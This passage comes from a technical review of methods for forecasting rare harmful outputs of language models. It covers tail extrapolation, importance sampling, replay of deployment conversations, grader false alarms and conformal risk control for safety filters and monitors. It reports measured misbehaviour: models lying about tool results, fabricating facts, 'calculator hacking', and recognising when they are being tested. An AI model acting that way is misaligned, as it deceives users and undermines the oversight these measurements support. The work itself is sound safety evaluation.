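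Both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level the model is safe in this game even if the forecast is inaccurate, so the gain in accuracy has little practical value. Accuracy matters more when the risk remains, so Schwarzer and Niekum developed a gentler version of the training, meant to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, which roughly halves the typical error. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

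Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempt on WildChat improved the forecasts, but the models lost the ability to reply, and most of the sampled answers consisted of asterisks. The safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour had been checking the wrong token. They do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

The score in the password game covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password further on. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with four billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none. But a developer who trains against a risk score always has to check that the model has become safer in ways the score doesn't measure.

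The method also requires p(x) for a deployment-sized set of prompts during training. A developer who has such a set can look up its worst prompts directly, so the training is useful mainly when the developer later needs many forecasts for new sets of the same kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new sets of the kinds they had trained on, and only on models with at most eight billion parameters. If a risky kind of prompt is missing from both the training sets and the sample, the training cannot directly correct for the omission.

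### Searching for failures and reweighting them

A tester can also draw prompts from a distribution that favours risky ones, instead of extrapolating from ordinary prompts. To correct for oversampling risky prompts, the tester weights each failure by the prompt's probability in deployment, D(x), divided by its probability in the tester's distribution. This is importance sampling again, applied to the prompts instead of the responses. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a few months before Jones and colleagues published their method.

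Wu and Hilton used very small models of one, two and four layers that always choose the most probable token, so each prompt either causes a failure or doesn't. They counted it as a failure when the model produced one particular token. The prompts were strings of random tokens of eight types, such as English words or pieces of computer code. In this artificial setting, they could measure the true probabilities of failure, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running more than four billion random prompts for each model and type. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these failures even once.

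They compared two versions of importance sampling with two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The better extrapolation method records the activity just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real records into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

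Importance sampling works only if the search finds failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled version of its input that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search for an input that produces a particular hash would find nothing, so the estimate would be zero. But you can easily work out the correct probability by treating the hashes as random.

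Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often fails to find a single prompt that produces them and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all their estimates using the known true probabilities before scoring them, which also removed the zeros. A developer can't make this adjustment for a real model because the true probabilities are unknown.

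Parulekar and Liu propose a method that works through the model's internal activity in stages, each closer to the rare output, and multiplies the stages' probabilities. It was more accurate than the older extrapolation method on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. The better choice therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

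Jones and colleagues point out that searching for failures can also turn up some that are too rare to occur in use, and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Reweighting deals with the first problem but not the second. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous, especially with AI systems that act in the real world.

The greatest practical obstacle is finding D(x), the probability of the exact prompt x in deployment, which the tester needs to weight the prompt correctly. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they generated their prompts from random tokens, but nobody can calculate the probability that a real user will send a particular message. The Gumbel-tail forecast needs only a representative sample of users' messages.

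## Finding out what people will ask

Every estimate of harm in deployment needs prompts that represent real use. Testers of ordinary software have the same need, and they start from an *operational profile*, a list of the operations users carry out and the probability of each. Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone system, where answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of the system's operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%.

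Suppose this system fails on 1 in 1,000 fax calls and 1 in 100,000 other operations. If 15% of operations are fax calls, it fails about once in 6,300 operations. In an office where only 1% are fax calls, the same system fails about once in 50,000. The system therefore has a definite failure rate only for a specific pattern of use.

A language model's mean harm rate depends on the query distribution D(x). The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) similarly defines the population for a software test as all possible scenarios of use, each represented as often as it occurs. Engineers can describe that population for a telephone system by listing the system's states and the probability of moving from each one to the next. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot, so developers have to sort prompts into broad categories or collect a sample of real ones.

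Dong and colleagues distinguish tests that assess reliability from tests designed to find as many failures as possible. In 2021 they knew of only two earlier studies that had used an operational profile to test machine learning components. Most safety benchmarks also look for failures, which helps developers repair a model but doesn't show how often it will fail in use.

### Clean results on the wrong prompts

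A clean result on one query distribution places no limit on the harm rate under another. Kaur proves this with a counterexample that takes two lines:

- A model always fails on one group of prompts and never on any other, and the group makes up one in a million test prompts but 99% of users' prompts.
- A test of 520 prompts then has a 99.95% chance of finding no harm, and the harm rate in use is 99%.

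To rule this out, a tester has to assume some link between the two distributions. For example, if no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test.

Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary use, represented by 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to each other, but only about 0.056 to the real queries.

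Part of that gap would appear for any benchmark on a single subject. Real queries cover so many subjects that two of them may also have little in common. But Kaur also compared the whole distributions, and the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Using both therefore doesn't bring a tester much closer to ordinary use.

These measurements don't cover attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests is supposed to differ from ordinary traffic, but it may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

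### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A developer who has only benchmark results can at least allow for how common each kind of request is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and propose this adjustment:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with shares from the WildChat collection.

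| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

Refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the estimated number of failures is about six times as high for sexual content because people ask for it far more often. The paper's own table swaps the two categories' shares, which makes violence look like the larger problem. The last column above corrects the swap.

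The adjustment counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. It also assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, although even paraphrases of one request can have very different harm probabilities. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and don't present the results as precise risk estimates.

The number of users matters as well as the mix of requests. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because ChatGPT has a 59% share of use in the calculation and Claude has 3%. Yu and colleagues say these figures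 illustrate possible exposure, since they did not observe any harm to teenagers.

### Replaying old conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a better source than public data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses conversations with its current model to forecast the behaviour of the next one:

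1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

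A random sample of past conversations contains each kind of prompt about as often as people send it, so the method doesn't require calculating D(x).

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the result of a tool. GPT-5 graded all the replies.

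The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-5.4, for which the team publicly registered its forecasts the day before looking at the production data. The team had also registered forecasts before the release, but replaced them after making the simulation more realistic. It therefore made the final forecasts after the model was already in use, but before seeing the outcomes.

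### How good the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a method OpenAI already used, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of disallowed content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

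Of the six misses by the challenging prompts, three concerned extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. The simulation also received credit for some very small predicted changes. It predicted that sexual content involving minors would rise from 7.3 to 7.9 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, and the actual rate rose from 7.2 to 12.3. When smaller changes count too, the simulation scores 20 of 27 and the challenging prompts score 16 of 27.

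The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The table shows this and other results.

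| Cases per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

One can forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Its better forecasts for lying about tools almost exactly offset its worse ones for fabricated facts, and calculator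 hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method is therefore most useful for rates that change substantially, but a developer doesn't know before the release which ones will.

A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the challenging prompts would. It did so in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But after seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse, so it doesn't count this result as confirmation.

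The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations the team checked, and almost certainly at least ten times. An automated search found nothing new, but this supports the hypothesis only if the search reliably detects anything that occurs ten times. The only evidence that it does is a single case from a retrospective test, in which the search found calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. OpenAI could therefore have caught that behaviour before release.

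### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. These prompts came from the right distribution, so any systematic difference from the real replies had to come from the simulation.

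The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the simulation was off mainly because it generated replies with different software from the software that serves users. The team has since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict users' behaviour. But the test compared successive versions of one chatbot over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the method would work if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the last.

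Tools pose a harder problem than the difference in software. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and the original files may have changed since the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To make the responses realistic, they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

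They then showed another model a real and a simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from random guessing.

### Whether the model notices the test

Replayed conversations should be hard for a model to recognise as a test, because they are real up to the point where the new model takes over. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones.

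The model's written reasoning showed the same pattern. In conventional alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. This similarity removes one of the main reasons to distrust a test result, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves similarly in simulated and real conversations.

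### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

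That is surprisingly good for data this old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds two more OpenAI models and reports where the approach fails. Six of its categories, including fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task, are closely tied to tool use. Prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

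Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. In Williams and colleagues' data, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled.

Public prompts let researchers compare companies on equal terms. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect the general quality of the models, and that the judge might favour OpenAI's models.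 A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

WildChat has passed a check against private data only for OpenAI's models. Its conversations came from ChatGPT, so they may be less representative of people who use other companies' chatbots, and only those companies can check whether that is the case.

### What a replay leaves out

The forecasts cover only part of the use of OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which let users avoid keeping a record. They also excluded users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data. People may well choose these options for their most sensitive questions, so the excluded conversations could have quite different rates of harm.

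The simulation also stops after one reply. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start, or how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but it may help with harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence.

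OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion responses a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen about 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. But this wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability that no old conversation calls for. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures inevitably come to light only in real use, and describes how to look for them in users' reactions.

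### Published rates from real use

Companies have begun to publish how often sensitive situations arise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

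The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages, because a user counts if they show such a sign even once in a week, however many other messages they send. For a service with 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. These figures describe what users write, so they estimate part of D(x) but not how often the model responds badly.

Anthropic has published estimates that also take the model's replies into account. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. It rated 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300, as posing a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

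The rate varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software makes up about 40% of Claude's use. If its share fell, the overall rate would rise even if Claude behaved as before.

Readers can't use such figures to compare companies. In Williams and colleagues' data from March 2026, 5.2 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Anthropic's figure is 76 in 100,000, but it counts whole conversations instead of single replies, and its category also includes invented information.

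### False alarms and rare events

All these rates come from automated graders, whose false alarms can outnumber the real cases when those are rare. The share of messages that a grader flags is

flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis. A grader that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 90 real cases and 1,000 false ones. The raw count would give a rate of 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate.

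In principle, a developer can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

But this requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. If people checked 10,000 harmless messages and found the grader had flagged ten, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0.048% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.07%, even though the true rate is 0.01%.

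Having people check the messages that the grader flagged is much more efficient. In a random sample of 1,000 flagged messages, they would find about 83 real cases, enough to estimate the number of detected cases to within about 20%. The cases that the grader missed are harder to count because they are scattered among a huge number of unflagged messages. Human labels aren't perfect either. When clinicians judged ChatGPT's responses to mental-health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

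Sharma and colleagues report that their screening model keeps almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and that over 95% of the larger model's grades are within one severity level of a person's. Even with these good results, many of the severe cases could be false alarms. If the larger model wrongly rated just 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

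False alarms also hide changes. If the true rate in the psychosis example fell by half, the flagged share would fall by only about 4%. The same effect could make a deployment simulation look more accurate than it is. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to the simulated and the real replies, so a constant rate of false alarms would appear in both and bring the two measured rates closer together. OpenAI had already validated these graders for its system cards, but a close match between forecast and outcome isn't further evidence that they are right.

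## What survives when the queries change

A harm rate that a developer measures on one month's traffic may not hold for the next. Suppose that in summer, 2% of an assistant's prompts are medical questions, and it answers 1 in 1,000 of them harmfully. It answers 1 in 100,000 of all other prompts harmfully, so its mean harm rate is about 3 in 100,000. If medical questions rise to 10% of traffic during flu season in December, the mean harm rate rises to about 11 in 100,000, even though every prompt has the same harm probability p(x) as before.

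Updating the model, editing the system prompt or replacing the judge changes p(x) itself. The total change in the mean harm rate is the sum of the two effects:

change in rate = Σ [D_new(x) − D_old(x)] · p_old(x) + Σ D_new(x) · [p_new(x) − p_old(x)]

A developer can separate the effect of new queries from the effect of a new system or judge by running the old system, with the old judge, on the new queries. The difference from the old result is the effect of the queries, and the rest of the change comes from the system or the judge. Research on monitoring makes the same distinction, according to *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026).

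A small edit to the system can affect its risk as much as a change in the queries. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that declines to answer when it is too uncertain, with a threshold chosen to keep its risk of error below 10%. With a new prompt template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the risk under the old threshold was 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold from examples that used this template lowered the risk to 6.7%. A template in formal academic language did not require a new threshold.

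### Reweighting old results

If only the queries have changed, a tester can reuse the old results through importance sampling, weighting each one by how much more common its prompt has become. With h = 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one,

w(x) = D_new(x) / D_old(x)

estimated new rate = average of w(x) · h over the old prompts

In the flu example, each medical question gets a weight of 5 and every other prompt a weight of about 0.92.

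In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) give an early method for turning such weights into a bound for language models. Their example is a hospital that has labelled summaries of another hospital's clinical notes, but only unlabelled notes of its own. They train a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones and derive the weights from it. They then keep each old case with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least the largest weight. About n/b of the n old cases remain, and these resemble a sample from the new distribution. Finally, they widen the bound to allow for errors in the weights.

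With b = 5, a summer test of 10,000 prompts shrinks to about 2,000, including all 200 medical questions. If none of the 10,000 prompts led to harm, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.03% for summer and 0.15% for December.

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on a severe change, from ordinary chat prompts to prompts people had written to draw out harmful answers. The bound from the ordinary prompts was a median toxicity score of 0.00078, but the actual median on the new prompts was 0.00083. The reweighted bound of 0.0154 held, though it was about 19 times the actual value. A median doesn't measure the worst responses, so this result is not evidence that the method works for rare harm.

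Uneven weights also waste data. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is about 7,500 for the 10,000 summer prompts. If medical questions had instead grown from 0.1% of traffic to 10%, it would be about 925. Even 7,500 is too optimistic, because medical questions cause over 90% of the harm in December and the test contains only 200 of them.

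Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Certify or Refuse*, which studies systems that must answer at least a set share of questions and get at most a set share of those answers wrong. In one family of simulations, the effective sample size of the whole data set had almost no relation to the number of labels needed (a rank correlation of 0.03). The effective sample size of just the questions the system answered was closely related to that number (0.94).

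The weights are hard to estimate. In a larger set of 1,024 simulated cases, Liu, Qiao and colleagues could certify 583 when they knew the exact weights, but only eight when they had to estimate them. No certificate was wrong either way.

Weights can also fail without warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated them from the internal representations of four classifiers that detect harmful text. For three of the four, the old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old prompt got the lowest permitted weight. Because the weights were all equal, the correction did nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped where Leong tested it, on prompts from a later period.

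No weighting can make up for prompts that are missing from the old data. If an assistant begins to accept photographs, its text-only record contains no results for photographs to reweight. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how anyone could give a useful bound for an arbitrary change without data from the new distribution.

A developer who has a sample of the new prompts can often just run the model on them, which requires no weights and no overlap. Reweighting is therefore most useful when labels are expensive or when the question is hypothetical, such as what would happen if medical use doubled.

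### Bounds for every nearby distribution

A tester who has no new prompts can assume that the new distribution is close to the old one and calculate the worst case. The result depends greatly on the measure of closeness.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. If it is at most 0.05, at most 5% of the traffic has moved. In the worst case, all of it has moved from prompts that never fail to prompts that always do, so

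new rate ≤ old rate + total variation distance

Another option is to cap the weights. If no prompt becomes more than B times as common as before,

new rate ≤ B · old rate

| Tested harm rate | Limit with a total variation distance of 0.05 | Limit with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 5.001% | 0.01% |

The first limit is useless for rare harm because the tested rate hardly affects it. A model that fails once in a billion times gets almost the same limit as one that fails once in 1,000 times. With the cap, a lower tested rate gives a lower limit. In the flu example, the total variation distance is 0.08, so the first limit is just over 8%. The largest weight is 5, so the cap gives a limit of 15 in 100,000, close to the actual rate of 11 in 100,000.

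Under a cap of 10, prompts that made up a tenth of the old traffic could still become all of the new traffic, a total variation distance of 0.9. But the cap does rule out prompts that were absent or extremely rare before becoming fairly common, and these are the prompts a test is most likely to have missed.

A tester can't determine the cap from the data. Suppose a prompt that always leads to harm was one in ten million of the old prompts and is one in 100,000 of the new ones. Its weight is 100, and it adds 1 in 100,000 to the mean harm rate. Samples of 10,000 old and 10,000 new prompts would have about a 90% chance of both missing it, in which case they would look the same as samples from traffic with a cap of 5. Even if the prompt appeared in the new sample, the tester couldn't tell from the old sample whether its weight was 100 or 100,000.

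Grouping the prompts by topic makes the weights easier to estimate, but it misses changes within a topic. Medical questions may have become five times as common overall while questions about children's doses became 50 times as common. Putting a cap on the weights requires a reason why use can't change more than that, for example that a pharmacy chatbot accepts only questions from a fixed menu. A cap is least plausible when attackers deliberately look for unusual prompts. OpenAI's replayed conversations suggest that changes in use between releases altered its measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, but they cover only one chatbot over a few months and don't rule out larger changes.

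A tester who knows only the cap still doesn't know the weights. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that such a tester has no generally reliable way to certify that a system meets both of their requirements, one on the share of questions answered and the other on the share of wrong answers, no matter how large the samples are.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Instead of predicting the harm rate, a developer can put a filter behind the model and choose how strict to make it. Suppose the filter gives each response a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. *Conformal risk control* chooses the threshold from n labelled responses, called the calibration set. It takes the most permissive threshold for which

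(harmful responses let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable chance that the next response is harmful and gets through. With 999 calibration responses and α = 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful ones. The added 1 counts the next response as a failure in advance.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) sets out two conditions for the guarantee. First, the calibration responses and the next response must be exchangeable, so that the next one is no more likely to be bad than any of the others. Second, a stricter threshold must never increase the loss. The number of harmful responses let through meets this condition, but their share among the released responses may not, because a stricter filter may block mostly harmless ones. Without the second condition, the expected loss can exceed the target. For 100 candidate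 thresholds and 10,000 calibration cases, the paper bounds the excess at 1.8 percentage points, which is far too much for rare harm.

Guaranteeing a very low rate of harm is difficult even when both conditions hold. The left side of the formula is never below 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 labelled responses, with no harmful ones let through. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too permissive. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this guarantee with a stricter rule that holds for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. The stricter rule typically needs more data.

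Their experiments also show how narrow the guarantee is. They set thresholds to limit false alarms (safe conversations that the monitor flags), and the limit held on two collections of harmful chats. On one collection, the monitor used a classifier that the collection's makers had trained for this kind of monitoring, and it caught nearly all the harmful responses. On the other, it used a general-purpose classifier and caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. A developer can use the same method to limit missed harm instead, but with a weak classifier the monitor will then flag many safe conversations.

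A change in the queries breaks exchangeability, and the threshold can then be badly wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested this with open models on tasks such as answering factual questions and finding names in text. The system withheld an answer if its confidence was below a threshold, which was meant to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers it gave. Kotte set the threshold on one data set, such as a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to another, such as a harder collection of search queries. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

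The transfers were very demanding. Without a threshold, the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%. Even if a system withholds only wrong answers, it has to withhold at least

(error rate − target) / (1 − target)

of all its answers to meet the target, which is a third at an error rate of 40% and 82% at 84%. The two transfers that met the target did so by withholding almost everything. None of the tasks measured harm, and a smaller change might have done less damage. But the developer would have had no warning, because nothing in the calibration data shows that the next data set will be harder.

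### Adjusting the threshold during use

Another approach is to correct the threshold as results come in. In *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the system sets a ceiling for the risk score of each response before seeing the score. If the ceiling is high, the system can take precautions, such as asking a person to review the response. A violation is a response whose score turns out to be above the ceiling. The ceiling depends on a level, α_t, which starts at the target share of violations, α, and changes after every response:

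α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − violation_t)

Here violation_t is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the ceiling. Any other response raises the level by 0.002, which lowers the ceiling slightly. The steps balance when one response in ten is a violation.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, restate the resulting guarantee. For a target below 50%, after T responses,

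difference between the share of violations and α ≤ (1 − α + γ) / (γ · T)

In the example, the share of violations is within about 1.2 percentage points of the target after 4,000 responses. This holds for any sequence of queries, even one an attacker chooses, and even if the model changes. The proof relies on the level staying close to the range between zero and one, which keeps the sum of all its steps small. When the level falls below zero, the ceiling becomes infinite and no violation is possible, so the level rises. When it goes above one, every response is a violation, so the level falls.

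Opoku and Banahene tested several versions on toxic text. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored each continuation. They sorted the prompts into four bands by toxicity and presented the bands in all 24 orders. The table gives the share of violations in the first 150 prompts after each change of band, for a target of 10%.

| How the ceiling is set | Violations after a change |
|---|---|
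| Once, at the start | 14.4% |
| From a sliding window of recent responses | 11.4% |
| Adaptive, short window | 10.0% |
| Adaptive, longer window | 9.5% |
| Adaptive, with more weight on similar past prompts | 9.5% |

A second model and classifier gave nearly the same results. Most of the improvement came from the adaptive update, and weighting similar prompts added little beyond a well-chosen window.

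A violation means that a response scored higher than the ceiling, so these percentages are not harm rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top tenth of scores began at 0.004 in the mildest band and at 0.58 in the most toxic band. Only 4.1% of all continuations scored above 0.5.

Some changes in the queries are also harmless. When Opoku and Banahene gave a small model exam questions from different subjects, its median risk score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across subjects, but the top tenth of scores began near 1 in every subject. A ceiling set at the start therefore worked as well as an adaptive one.

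A guarantee on the long-run average is weak when harm is rare. For a target of one in a million and the same step size, the guarantee takes about 51 million responses to come within one in a million of the target. If the first response is a violation, the level becomes negative, and the system treats about the next million responses as dangerous. After ten million responses without a violation, the level has risen by 0.2, and ten violations in a row would still leave the average on target. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to such averages for a hospital with a contractual limit on errors, because later good answers can't undo an earlier incident.

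The method also needs the risk score of each response afterwards. Kotte used a version that counts a withheld answer as a success, so a system that releases only a tenth of its answers can meet a 10% target even if every answer it releases is wrong. When the data changed gradually, this version reduced the number of settings that missed the target from 15 of 25 to one. But it missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers between data sets at each of seven step sizes.

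However, Kotte's printed update rule lowers the required confidence after an error, so the system would release more answers when it should release fewer. Unless this is a misprint, these results are poor evidence about adaptive conformal inference.

### Alarms after release

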